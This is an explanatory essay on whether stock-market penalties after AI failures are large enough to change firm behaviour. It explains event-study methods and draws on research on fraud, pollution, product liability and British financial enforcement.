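# Do capital markets penalize AI safety and reliability failures enough to change firm behaviour?

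## How a market penalty is measured

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails in public, such as when a chatbot gives customers false answers or an automated car hits a pedestrian, the share price of a publicly traded company behind it may fall within hours of the news. Such falls interest economists because they could partly substitute for regulation. A profit-seeking firm takes a precaution (spending or delay that makes a failure less likely or less harmful) only if the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the precaution's cost. A large enough fall in the share price could make precautions worthwhile even where no law requires them.

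People disagree about whether this happens in AI. Some think customers and investors abandon a careless firm, so that it loses far more than any fine. Others think share prices reflect only the losses the firm itself bears, not the harm to third parties. A more sceptical view is that investors react to headlines, regardless of the underlying harm. All three views concern the market penalty, which is the share value a firm loses because of news of a failure. Share prices move every day for many reasons, so a stock chart does not show how much of a fall the news caused.

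### From a share price to an abnormal return

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price is, in effect, investors' joint estimate of those profits, discounted for time and risk: a dollar due in ten years counts for less than a dollar due tomorrow, and a doubtful dollar for less than a safe one. In the simplest case investors expect the same profit every year for ever, and the value of the company is

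value = yearly profit ÷ required yearly return.

If investors expect a company to earn $100 billion every year and require a 5% return, the company is worth $2 trillion. The textbook chapter *Event Studies* points out that news can change that value only by changing expected cash flows or the discount rate, which is the return investors require. If a failure leads investors to expect $97 billion a year instead, the company loses $60 billion of value. It loses nearly as much if they still expect $100 billion but require 5.15% because they now think the business is riskier. We can't tell from the price alone which of the two has happened.

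Economists use event studies to separate the effect of news on a share price from other influences. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traces the method to work on stock splits published in 1933 and dates its modern form to the late 1960s. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, counted 565 papers with event study results published in five leading journals between 1974 and 2000.

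The researcher first fixes the day on which investors learned the news, and an event window around it. The window often takes in the following day as well, because companies release a good deal of news after the exchange has closed. Next comes an estimation period, typically the 120 or 250 trading days before the window, which shows how the share behaves in ordinary times. The window itself stays out of this period, since otherwise the event would distort the benchmark against which the researcher means to judge it. On the data from the estimation period the researcher fits the market model, a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the return of a broad stock index:

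share return = alpha + beta × market return + noise.

Alpha is the share's average daily return when the index is flat. Beta is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the index falls 1%. The noise is the part of the share's return that the line doesn't explain, and its standard deviation measures how far the return tends to be from the line on a normal day.

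A share's abnormal return on a given day is its actual return minus its expected return (alpha + beta × market return). Adding up the abnormal returns for each day of the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. A study of many events averages the CARs and divides that average by its standard error, which estimates how much the average would typically vary by chance. If the result is above 1.96 or below -1.96, chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time, and researchers by convention call the effect significant.

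Averaging across many events makes small effects detectable. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. In 238 of them, earnings fell short of analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%. The average abnormal return on the day of such an announcement was −0.679%, which is too small to notice in a single share. But averaging across the 238 announcements cancelled out most of the noise and reduced the standard error to 0.098%, which put the effect almost seven standard errors from zero.

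### One failure at one firm

Most arguments about AI failures concern a single company on a single day, where the method is much weaker. Suppose a share with a beta of 1.2 and an alpha of zero falls 3.6% on the day a failure comes to light, while the market falls 0.5%. The market model predicts a return of 1.2 × −0.5% = −0.6%. The abnormal return is therefore −3.6% − (−0.6%) = −3.0%, a loss of $60 billion for a company worth $2 trillion.

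If the share's daily noise has a standard deviation of 1.5%, an abnormal return has to reach 1.96 × 1.5% = 2.94% to count as significant, which at this company means about $59 billion. The $60 billion loss only just qualifies. A $40 billion loss would not be statistically distinguishable from daily noise, even though it would be far larger than almost any fine.

The 1.5% figure is not unusually high. Kothari and Warner found that the daily standard deviation of returns for listed American companies from 1990 to 2002 averaged 5.3% overall and 1.4% in the least volatile tenth. Their figures include market movements, which the market model removes, but they suggest that the example describes a large and fairly steady company. For a smaller company, the threshold would usually be a higher percentage of its value.

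When statistical power is low, meaning that a test has a poor chance of detecting a real effect, the single-firm losses that reach significance also tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the true loss is 1%, or $20 billion. It reaches significance only if unrelated price movements that day add almost 2% to it, which happens about one time in ten. The measured loss is then at least $59 billion, about three times the true one. Dove, Heath and Heaton (2019), in *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation*, found this bias in event studies used in litigation and developed corrections for it. The same caution applies to lists of famous AI blunders and the billions they "wiped off" a company, because such lists leave out the blunders after which the price barely moved.

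Pooling events helps because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of events. With 25 independent events of the kind just described, the threshold drops from 2.94% to 0.59%. But the pooled estimate describes the average failure and may not fit any particular one.

### What can mislead

The most obvious problem is other news on the same day. In July 2020, the American chipmaker Intel disclosed serious delays to its next generation of chips along with its quarterly results, so a single abnormal return covers both. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* notes that event studies have limited ability to divide a price movement among news items released together. Minute-by-minute prices sometimes help if the items came out at different times.

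Leaks and expectations, by contrast, hide part of the loss. In MacKinlay's example, companies with bad earnings had a CAR of −0.86% by the day before the announcement and −1.74% by the day after. A study that looked only at the announcement would have missed about half of the fall. Expectations can hide losses even without a leak. If investors put the chance of a $60 billion failure at 40%, the price already reflects $24 billion of the loss, and the news removes only the remaining $36 billion. Because an abnormal return measures surprise, a small fall at a company with a record of failures may mean either that investors do not care or that they expected the failure.

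The news itself can also make prices more erratic. If some firms in a sample lose heavily after a failure while others gain, returns vary more on the event day than in the estimation period, and a test that assumes the earlier variance will too often find effects that do not exist. In *Event-study methodology under conditions of event-induced variance*, Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen (1991) drew 250 random samples of 50 shares, gave each share a random event date, and added an artificial shock that averaged zero but doubled the variance. A sound test at the 5% level should report an effect in about 5% of such samples, but the traditional test did so in 20.8%. Their remedy, now standard, is to divide each abnormal return by that share's ordinary volatility, then judge the average by how widely these adjusted returns differ across firms on the event day. This restores the error rate to roughly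 5%, but it needs many firms. It cannot be applied to a single company, so the $59 billion threshold in the worked example is, if anything, too low.

Averaging also assumes that the events are independent. If one piece of news affects 25 AI companies on the same day, their shares move together and the sample provides much less information than 25 separate events would. A correlation of 0.1 between each pair of abnormal returns makes the true noise in the average 1.84 times what the simple formula gives, and raises the rate of false findings from 5% to about 29%. Boehmer and colleagues found little harm from shared event dates in simulations using randomly drawn shares, but warned that firms from one industry might behave differently. Kolari and Pynnonen (2010) examined that case in *Event Study Testing with Cross-Sectional Correlation of Abnormal Returns*. They concluded that even fairly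 low correlation is a serious problem and added a further correction to the test. These adjustments can change a study's conclusion, as in one study of cyber incidents (discussed below under data breaches) where a loss was no longer statistically significant after correction.

The benchmark is a particular worry in AI. An event study uses an index to estimate what a firm's return would have been without the news, and this fails when the news also moves the index. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, show that the error can go either way. Intel's delay raised the share price of its rival AMD, so an industry index that includes AMD makes Intel's predicted return too high and overstates its abnormal loss. In June 2021, the American drug regulator approved an Alzheimer's treatment from Biogen, and shares of Eli Lilly, which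 was developing a similar treatment, also rose. In that case, an industry index would understate Biogen's abnormal gain.

AI news can affect share prices more widely than that. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released a tool for legal work, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. If the failure in the worked example had frightened investors about AI in general and caused the market's whole 0.5% fall, the company's loss would be the full 3.6%, or $72 billion. The event study would have wrongly attributed $12 billion of that to general market movements. Johannesson and colleagues suggest trying several benchmarks, leaving out affected peers or looking at prices within the day. None of these fully solves the problem when a few very large technology companies make up much of the index.

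Even a clean estimate measures only what investors thought. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* points out that the method cannot show whether a price change was rational. According to the review in *Event Studies*, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between the CAR at the announcement of a company takeover and the value the deal later created.

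### What counts as a lasting loss

If investors judge a failure correctly on the first day, the price drops at once to its new level and needs no further adjustment. On a chart of the CAR, a permanent loss is therefore a step down followed by a flat line. The flat line means that the full loss remains, though people sometimes take it as a sign that the market has "moved on". The bad earnings announcements in MacKinlay's study come close to this pattern. The CAR fell to −1.74% by the day after the news and stood at −1.26% twenty days after it, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

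A temporary loss shows up as a CAR that climbs back towards zero, which is different from the share price returning to its old level. Suppose the share in the worked example fell from $100.00 to $96.40 and is back at $100.00 two months later, a rise of 3.7%. If the market rose 5% over those two months, a share with a beta of 1.2 should have risen 6%. The share has therefore fallen a further 2.3 percentage points behind its benchmark, and shareholders have recovered none of the abnormal loss. In a falling market, a share can make up its entire abnormal loss without regaining its old price.

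The method is weakest over the periods in which a recovery would take place. Each extra day adds noise, and if the days are independent, the noise in a CAR grows with the square root of the number of days. For the $2 trillion company, the smallest loss that would count as significant grows as follows.

| Length of window | Noise in the CAR | Smallest significant loss, one event | Smallest significant average loss, 25 events |
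|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5% | 2.9% ($59 billion) | 0.6% |
| 3 days | 2.6% | 5.1% ($102 billion) | 1.0% |
| 21 days (about a month) | 6.9% | 13.5% ($269 billion) | 2.7% |
| 250 days (about a year) | 23.7% | 46.5% ($930 billion) | 9.3% |

The company could lose a third of its value to the failure over a year, and the loss would still not be statistically significant. Kothari and Warner give a comparable figure for shares of average volatility. If an abnormal return of 10% falls on one known day, a test on a sample of six companies detects it practically every time. If the same 10% is spread over six months, the test misses it in about a third of samples, even with 200 companies in each.

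Errors in the benchmark also accumulate over time. Shares return about 0.05% on an average day, so using a beta of 1.0 when the true beta is 1.5 shifts a one-day estimate by a few hundredths of a percent. Over a year, the same error grows to around 6%, or $120 billion for the company in the example. *Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) simulated multi-year studies and found that tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time sometimes gave them more than 30% of the time.

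A study that finds a significant loss over three days but an insignificant one over six months has usually shown only that its estimate became less precise, not that the penalty vanished. To show a recovery, it would have to find a significant rise after the initial fall. Even then, the rise might reflect later good news, such as a successful repair, and would not prove that investors had initially overreacted.

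### Direct cost and reputational loss

A market penalty combines direct cost and reputational loss. The direct cost is what the firm pays for the failure in fines, damages, repairs and replacement. The reputational loss is the part of the penalty that exceeds the expected direct cost. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) define reputational loss as the fall in the present value of future cash flows caused by lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs.

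Nobody observes reputational loss directly, so researchers estimate it by subtracting other losses from the total fall in a firm's share value. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, by Karpoff and colleagues, covers 585 American firms that the securities regulator pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Part of the fall in these firms' value only removed what the false accounts had added, so that part has to be subtracted first. For each dollar of false value, a firm lost that dollar when the truth came out and another $3.08, of which $0.36 was expected legal penalties and $2.71 was reputational loss. The split looks quite different for environmental violations. In research summarised by the asset manager Mirova, reputation accounted for about 20% of the share loss after cases first reported at settlement were excluded, and this portion was statistically indistinguishable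 from zero.

Reputational loss is estimated by subtracting expected fines and repairs from the measured penalty, so errors in either figure carry over into the estimate. In the worked example the measured penalty is $60 billion, give or take $59 billion. If investors expect fines and repairs of $15 billion, the best estimate of the reputational loss is $45 billion, but the data are consistent with anything from minus $14 billion to $104 billion. The $15 billion is also a guess at what investors expected on the day, and such guesses are often based on fines that regulators set years later. The estimate can also include losses that have little to do with trust, such as those caused by the prospect of new regulation for the whole industry or the discovery that a product is worse than investors had thought.

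### Which failures enter the data

AI reliability failures and safety failures often harm different people. In a reliability failure, the system does its job wrongly or stops working, as when a customer service chatbot misstates a company's refund policy. This mostly hurts customers, who can take their business elsewhere. In a safety failure, the system injures people, breaks into other systems or does other damage beyond poor performance, as when an automated car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian may never have bought anything from the company. A reliability failure can also become a safety failure, as when a facial recognition system picks out the wrong face and the police then arrest an innocent person.

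Many researchers who study large numbers of such events start from public collections of AI incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. One of the main collections is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group and modelled on transport accident records. Anyone may submit a report, typically a link to a news article, and the site encourages submissions even from people who doubt that an event qualifies. Editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The criteria are deliberately broad and cover the pedestrian's death, the wrongful arrest, and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash. Very few people do much of the work. The site credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors together.

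Such a database includes only failures that journalists wrote about and that volunteers and editors then noticed. It omits failures that companies kept quiet, or that happened in countries or languages the contributors do not follow, so every study that uses it omits them too. Researchers also need to check the dates, because the harm may occur months before the article that reveals it, and investors can react only to the article. An event study requires a traded share, which excludes failures at privately held developers unless they affect a listed partner or owner.

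These gaps matter little for measuring how investors respond to bad press, but they matter a good deal for deterrence, because a firm weighing a precaution has to consider all the failures it might prevent, including those that would never become public. If a public failure costs the company in the example $60 billion and only one failure in ten becomes public, the expected penalty per failure is $6 billion.

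## The case that reputation disciplines firms

People who expect markets to discipline AI companies rely on the fact that a damaged reputation can reduce a firm's sales for years, whereas a fine is a one-time cost. Their argument comes from the economics of products whose quality buyers discover only after paying.

### Why a trusted seller can charge more

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced its promises. In their model, buyers can check before purchase only that a product meets some minimum standard, and must trust the seller for any quality above that. A seller that delivers less than it promised saves money once, but every buyer then hears about it and none will pay that seller for high quality again.

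This threat is not enough by itself. Competition tends to push the price down to the cost of production, and a seller that makes nothing extra on honest sales loses nothing when those sales stop, so it will cheat. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality, so high quality disappears even though people want it. A price above cost solves this by giving the seller a premium that it keeps only while buyers trust it. Klein and Leffler liken the premium to "protection money" and trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

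Suppose good service costs a firm $90 per customer each year, while poor service, which customers cannot at first tell from good, costs $60. At a price of $90, an honest firm makes no extra profit and a cheat makes $30 per customer before customers find out. At $92, the honest firm makes $2 per customer every year, which is worth $2 ÷ 0.05 = $40 today at 5% interest. The cheat makes $32 at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards, which is worth about $30.50 today. Honesty is more profitable at any price above $91.50.

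The required premium depends heavily on how soon customers notice the poor service and how much the firm values future profits. If customers took five years to notice, the premium would have to exceed about $8.30. If they noticed within a year but the firm discounted future profits at 50% a year, as a start-up close to running out of money might, the premium would have to exceed $15.

A premium also attracts competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms then compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or a shop fitted out for one brand. This spending serves as collateral, and buyers who see it can infer that the firm has a lot to lose. An AI model that was expensive to train could also serve as collateral if a disgraced developer could neither sell it nor use it for something else.

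The arrangement breaks down if everyone knows when the firm will stop trading. The firm has no future sales to protect in its last year, so buyers won't trust it then. It then has nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The arrangement can still work if the final date is uncertain.

### When a precaution pays

Klein and Leffler's seller knows whether it is cheating. An AI developer more often has to decide how much risk to run, for example by testing a model for another month or releasing it now. A developer guided by profit takes a precaution only if

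fall in yearly chance of failure × loss per failure > yearly cost of precaution.

A precaution that costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 6% to 2% pays for itself only if each failure would cost the firm more than $1 billion ($40 million ÷ 0.04). If a $100 million fine were the only loss, the firm could justify spending only $4 million a year on it.

Lost customers could make up the difference if they stayed away long enough. Investors value the previous section's $2 trillion company at 20 times its yearly profit, so a permanent $50 million fall in yearly profit would cost shareholders $1 billion. If the customers came back after a year, the loss would be about $48 million, which would justify spending less than $2 million a year on precautions.

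A $1 billion loss is 0.05% of that company's value, far below the $59 billion threshold for detecting the effect of a single failure. The market penalty could therefore be large enough to justify the precaution but too small to detect.

For reputation to discipline firms, customers must learn of failures and be able to take their business elsewhere, investors must foresee the lost sales, and managers must care about the share price. When investors foresee lost sales, the share price falls before the sales do, which can make even a short-sighted manager take future losses into account. A manager who plans to leave in two years might ignore sales lost in year five, but not a fall this week in the value of their own shares.

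### What fraud costs a firm

The best-known evidence for this view concerns fraud. Karpoff and Lott (1993), in *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud*, studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to a University of Washington news release about the research, the companies lost an average of $60.8 million in share value. Fines, restitution and other legal costs accounted for 5.5% of that, or about $3.3 million. The rest, according to the release, came from lost future sales and higher costs.

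Karpoff and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a later study of 585 American firms that misstated their accounts. The firms' shares fell by an average of 25% relative to the market on the day the first sign of trouble emerged. Among the 384 firms with full data, the combined loss over all the days on which news of a case came out averaged 38%. Legal penalties, including settlements with shareholders, averaged less than $24 million per firm, and regulators fined only 47 of the 585.

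The 384 firms lost $152.5 billion in total. About $102 billion of that was reputational loss, roughly 7.5 times the legal penalties. If AI failures followed the same ratio, a legal penalty of about $118 million would bring the total loss to $1 billion, enough to make the precaution in the example worthwhile.

As Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, the losses were also larger at firms that depended more on implicit contracts, which are promises that trading partners rely on without a court to enforce them. The energy trader Enron, which collapsed after an accounting scandal, is an extreme case. Karpoff points out in the University of Washington release that Enron still made $880 million in 2000 after restating its profits. Even if half of that was false, its core business was profitable, but that business failed too because buyers and sellers of electricity no longer trusted Enron to keep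 its side of a deal.

The estimates have weaknesses that could make them too low or too high. About half of the 384 firms failed or left the stock exchange while their cases were still running, and the study could not count losses after trading stopped. But its "reputational loss" includes the cost of new controls and of managers' time spent on the investigation, which a firm can incur even if nobody loses trust in it. The sample also contains only firms that regulators caught, so it is a poor guide to the penalty a firm expects beforehand.

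A bigger difficulty is that the ratio may not carry over to AI. Fraud shows that a firm's managers lie, which casts doubt on their other promises. When a chatbot misstates a refund policy, it exposes a fault in a product that most customers already knew was imperfect. The fraud studies therefore apply better to a developer that hides a known danger than to one whose model makes a mistake.

### Whether markets can replace liability law

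Dangerous products are a better comparison. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that market forces are often strong enough that manufacturers of widely sold goods don't need to be held legally responsible for injuries their products cause to customers. They reason that well-informed customers will pay for safety. If a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of expected injuries, buyers will pay $25 more for a saw that has one, and the manufacturer will fit it without the threat of a lawsuit.

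Their examples show how sharply customers can react. In 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Sales of Odwalla juices fell by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in them killed one person and made about sixty ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. Customers can also reward precautions. Tylenol recovered to a 24% share by the end of 1982, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave away coupons.

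Polinsky and Shavell expect reputation to discipline firms best when goods are widely sold, because journalists and regulators watch those goods closely and large firms have more sales to lose. They argue that reputation and safety regulation together leave little for liability to add, and that liability is expensive, with more than a dollar in legal costs for every dollar that reaches victims. The studies they cite, of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, found no measurable improvement in safety from liability. They concede that customers respond weakly to harms that are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product.

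Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that this argument demands much stronger evidence for liability than for markets. It requires difficult statistical studies to show that liability works, but accepts a handful of striking sales declines as proof that markets do. One of those declines, Tylenol's, came after a criminal tampered with the capsules, so it is little evidence of how customers punish a careless manufacturer. Aircraft are also unusual because the engineering that makes them fly is largely the engineering that makes them safe, and manufacturers would work hard on it with or without lawsuits.

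They add that customers often learn about defects too late. Defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. In interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter published in 1983, executives of large firms indicated that product liability influenced their design decisions more than reputation did, although they often could not tell what changes the law required.

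Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging point is that the market depends on the law for much of its information. Lawsuits can uncover and publicize a product's dangers, and customers may leave only because of that publicity. If so, abolishing liability would weaken reputational discipline too. The fraud studies have the same problem because regulators' investigations produced some of the news that moved share prices, so a reputational loss 7.5 times the legal penalty does not show that firms would have suffered that loss without the legal process.

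Sales figures also leave open how much value shareholders lost, a question that event studies of recalls and air crashes address directly.

### Whether AI customers can learn and leave

MacLeod surveys research on how people enforce contracts and concludes that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on the kind of good or service. AI products range from models that banks buy after months of testing to free chatbots that people consult about their health.

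Business customers come closest to the buyers in Klein and Leffler's model. A bank choosing an AI model for customer service can test several on thousands of old enquiries before it signs a contract, and can record mistakes afterwards. This works well for common errors: if the bank handles 10,000 enquiries a day, a model that gets one in a hundred wrong will make about 100 mistakes daily. But a dangerous failure that occurs once in ten million answers would appear at that bank only about once in three years. A developer serving a thousand such banks would produce about one a day, and might know far more about the danger than any single customer. The banks could learn about such failures by sharing information, as Klein and Leffler assume buyers do, but a bank may prefer to keep an embarrassing failure quiet.

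Consumers are in a weaker position. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together often cannot tell that the answer is wrong, and may not connect a later illness with it. Polinsky and Shavell expect markets to respond least to harms like these. Press attention to popular chatbots helps more with spectacular failures than with routine ones. People who use a model inside another company's app may not know who built it. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers cannot identify the producer, the whole industry bears the loss from poor quality, so each firm has less reason to maintain quality.

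Customers who learn of a failure also need an alternative supplier. A business that uses a model through a simple software connection can switch to a rival after repeating its tests. Switching costs more if the business has built its internal tools and staff training around one supplier, and it brings no benefit if rivals fail just as often. Consumers can cancel a monthly subscription. When a free user leaves, the developer loses no subscription payment but may lose advertising revenue or a future subscriber. If one in twenty free users would eventually have paid $240 a year, losing a million free users would reduce yearly sales by $12 million, compared with $240 million for losing a million subscribers at the same price.

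Investors have to judge how many customers will leave and how much profit those customers would have brought in, which is hard when a company does not report its AI sales separately. Rapid growth should make the penalty larger, since a firm that loses trust early also loses the customers it would have gained later. Klein and Leffler find that firms with growing demand therefore need a smaller premium to stay honest. But a race for customers can reverse this effect. If a developer believes that the first company to release a product will keep most of the market, the gain from skipping a month of testing may exceed any loss of reputation that investors could foresee.

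Managers have reason to care about the share price if their pay or jobs depend on it. Founder control can weaken that incentive, and a privately held developer has no daily share price to protect, although it can still lose customers.

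## The case that markets charge only for losses that return to the firm

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a dishonest seller by taking their business elsewhere. Many victims of corporate failures can't do that because they never bought anything from the firm. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers have no direct reason to buy less if the plating is as good as before. Economists call this an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction.

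The fishermen's losses lower the company's share price only if investors expect the company to have to pay for them, for example through a lawsuit or a fine. A share price can therefore be an accurate estimate of the company's value and still contain very little information about the harm it does.

### The gap between the firm's loss and society's

Take again the precaution that costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious failure from 6% to 2%. Suppose a failure does $5 billion of harm, mostly to outsiders, and only 10% of it ($500 million) comes back to the firm. That could happen if victims won compensation after one failure in five and then recovered half of their losses. The yearly savings from the precaution are

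for society: 0.04 × $5 billion = $200 million

for the firm: 0.04 × $500 million = $20 million.

The precaution would gain society $160 million a year after its cost, but the firm would lose $20 million, so a firm guided by profit would decline it. It would do so even if its managers knew the risk exactly and investors priced its shares perfectly. The precaution is profitable only if more than 20% of the harm returns to the firm.

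*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) uses a numerical example to show how liability changes how much care an injurer takes. An accident that causes losses of 100 has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Adding the cost of care to the expected losses gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. An injurer who pays for all accident losses faces these same totals and chooses moderate care, while one who never pays for them takes no care.

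With these numbers, an injurer who pays for half of the losses takes no care, because moderate care costs 3 and saves it only 2.5. It will take care only if it bears more than 60% of the losses.

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for every accident it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Shavell shows that negligence can produce the right amount of care but too much of the dangerous activity, since a careful injurer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. A robotaxi company that took due care and doubled its mileage would injure about twice as many pedestrians and still owe nothing. Anglo-American law generally applies negligence and keeps strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting and transporting nuclear materials.

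### When the harm exceeds what the firm is worth

Even a rule that makes a firm pay for all the harm it causes fails if the firm cannot afford to pay. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

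In Shavell's model, society wants to minimize

cost of care + chance of accident × harm.

If the injurer's assets are smaller than the harm, and it cares only about its average outcome, it instead minimizes

cost of care + chance of accident × assets.

An injurer gains less than society does from each reduction in the chance of an accident, so it takes too little care. If its assets are small enough, it takes none.

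A start-up worth $500 million that is fully liable for a $5 billion failure can lose only $500 million. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of that failure by four percentage points saves the start-up $20 million a year on average, as much as it would save a large company that bears 10% of the harm. Large companies have the same problem with larger disasters. If a precaution removed a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a catastrophe that does $20 trillion of harm, it would save society $20 billion a year on average. The shareholders of a $2 trillion company would save at most $2 billion a year, so they would reject the precaution if it cost $5 billion a year. Counting reputational losses does not change this, because legal and reputational losses together cannot exceed the value of the company.

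A negligence rule makes the problem less severe. Under strict liability, the start-up would take the $40 million precaution only if the start-up were worth more than $1 billion. Under negligence, a start-up that takes due care isn't liable, so the precaution eliminates the full 6% chance of losing everything and pays for itself once the start-up is worth about $670 million. But this works only if courts can determine what due care required, which may be hard for a new technology.

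Shavell also considers requiring firms to insure themselves. This works well if the insurer can observe precautions and charge careful firms less. If it can't, full insurance leaves the firm with no reason to take care, which may be worse than leaving it uninsured. Requiring a minimum level of assets keeps out firms that could not pay for a disaster, but it also excludes some that could afford the expected harm. Safety regulation and criminal penalties do not depend on the firm's wealth, though regulators must know which precautions to demand.

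### Pollution and the size of the fine

Pollution is a good test of this view because most of its victims are outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examined 478 violations from 1980 to 2000. It measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report and compared them with the penalties in the 148 cases where those could be documented. The 1999 paper was an earlier version that covered 283 cases from the *Wall Street Journal*'s index, including a ruptured tank that spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma.

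According to Mirova's summary of the 2005 study, shares fell by an average of 1.69% on allegations of a violation and 1.58% on formal charges. Fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and cleanup or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. In cases where the penalties were known, they averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but the shares had lost only 0.62%.

Companies lost less in share value than they paid, probably in part because many cases first reached the newspaper when they were settled. These made up 143 of the 283 cases in the 1999 version, and their average abnormal return was almost exactly zero, presumably because investors had already heard about the dispute. Even without the settlement cases, the reputational part of the loss was small and statistically insignificant. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law rather than by reputation.

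Differences between the cases mostly support that conclusion. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more share value, while the type of environmental harm made no clear difference. But share losses did not track clean-up costs, as they should under the theory, since the company pays those too. Investors may have found clean-up costs harder to predict on the day of the news. The penalties were certainly hard to predict. In the 1999 data, the average fine or award was $9.4 million but the median was $600,000, and neither company size nor the type of violation reliably explained the amounts.

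Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the original result. They also found that share prices fell less in more recent cases, again with no significant reputational loss on average.

If a polluter's share price falls mainly because investors expect legal penalties, the fall will be too small to deter pollution whenever the penalties are. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of American civil cases against factories and other fixed sources under the Clean Air Act, estimates that breaking the law was profitable in 36% of cases even after the fine. It also estimates that almost every large violation was profitable, and that penalties would have to be four times higher to remove the gains from breaking the law.

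### Customers and strangers in British finance

The pollution studies do not directly compare harm to outsiders with harm to customers, and investors often learned about the cases in stages. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided both problems by studying British enforcement cases. Between 2001 and early 2011, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare in Britain, so investors did not have to estimate the cost of later litigation.

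The researchers began with 341 enforcement announcements, 83 of which concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases that had leaked, cases where the amount of compensation was unknown, and cases that coincided with a change of owner or other company news, which left 40. In 26 of these, the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, for example through the sale of unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example through weak checks against money laundering. The researchers used the market model and a three-day event window. All figures in the table are averages, as a percentage of the company's value.

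| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0% |
| Abnormal return not explained by payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Companies that harmed third parties paid larger fines on average, yet their share prices did not fall measurably. When customers or investors were the victims, the unexplained loss was more than seven times what the company had to pay. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues estimated the reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together.

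The unexplained losses did not differ significantly between misconduct that had clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, and misconduct that had not, such as failing to protect customers' data. This weighs against the objection that the companies lost value because they had to give up a profitable practice rather than because customers trusted them less.

The result for third parties is less certain than the table suggests. With only 14 cases, the data are consistent with an average abnormal return anywhere from about −2% to +2.5%, so the study could have missed a loss ten times the average fine. The harms were also mild or hard to see. Half of the cases were failures to report transactions properly, and investors might respond differently to a death. Other features of the cases also explained some of the difference between the two groups, which shrank from 2.8 to 1.5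 percentage points but remained significant after the researchers controlled for company size, the size of the payment, the industry and whether the case came after mid-2007.

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers. Customers also penalize the firm themselves, which third parties usually can't do.

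### How harm to outsiders can become a cost

Critics of this view reply that outsiders have more power than the fishermen in the example. They can sue or press politicians for new rules. Employees may leave a company they are ashamed of, or ask for more pay to stay. Customers may boycott it out of sympathy for the victims, and investors with social aims may refuse to hold its shares. Karpoff and colleagues discuss several of these possibilities in the 1999 paper, and add that a company with a bad environmental record may find it harder to get permission for its next plant.

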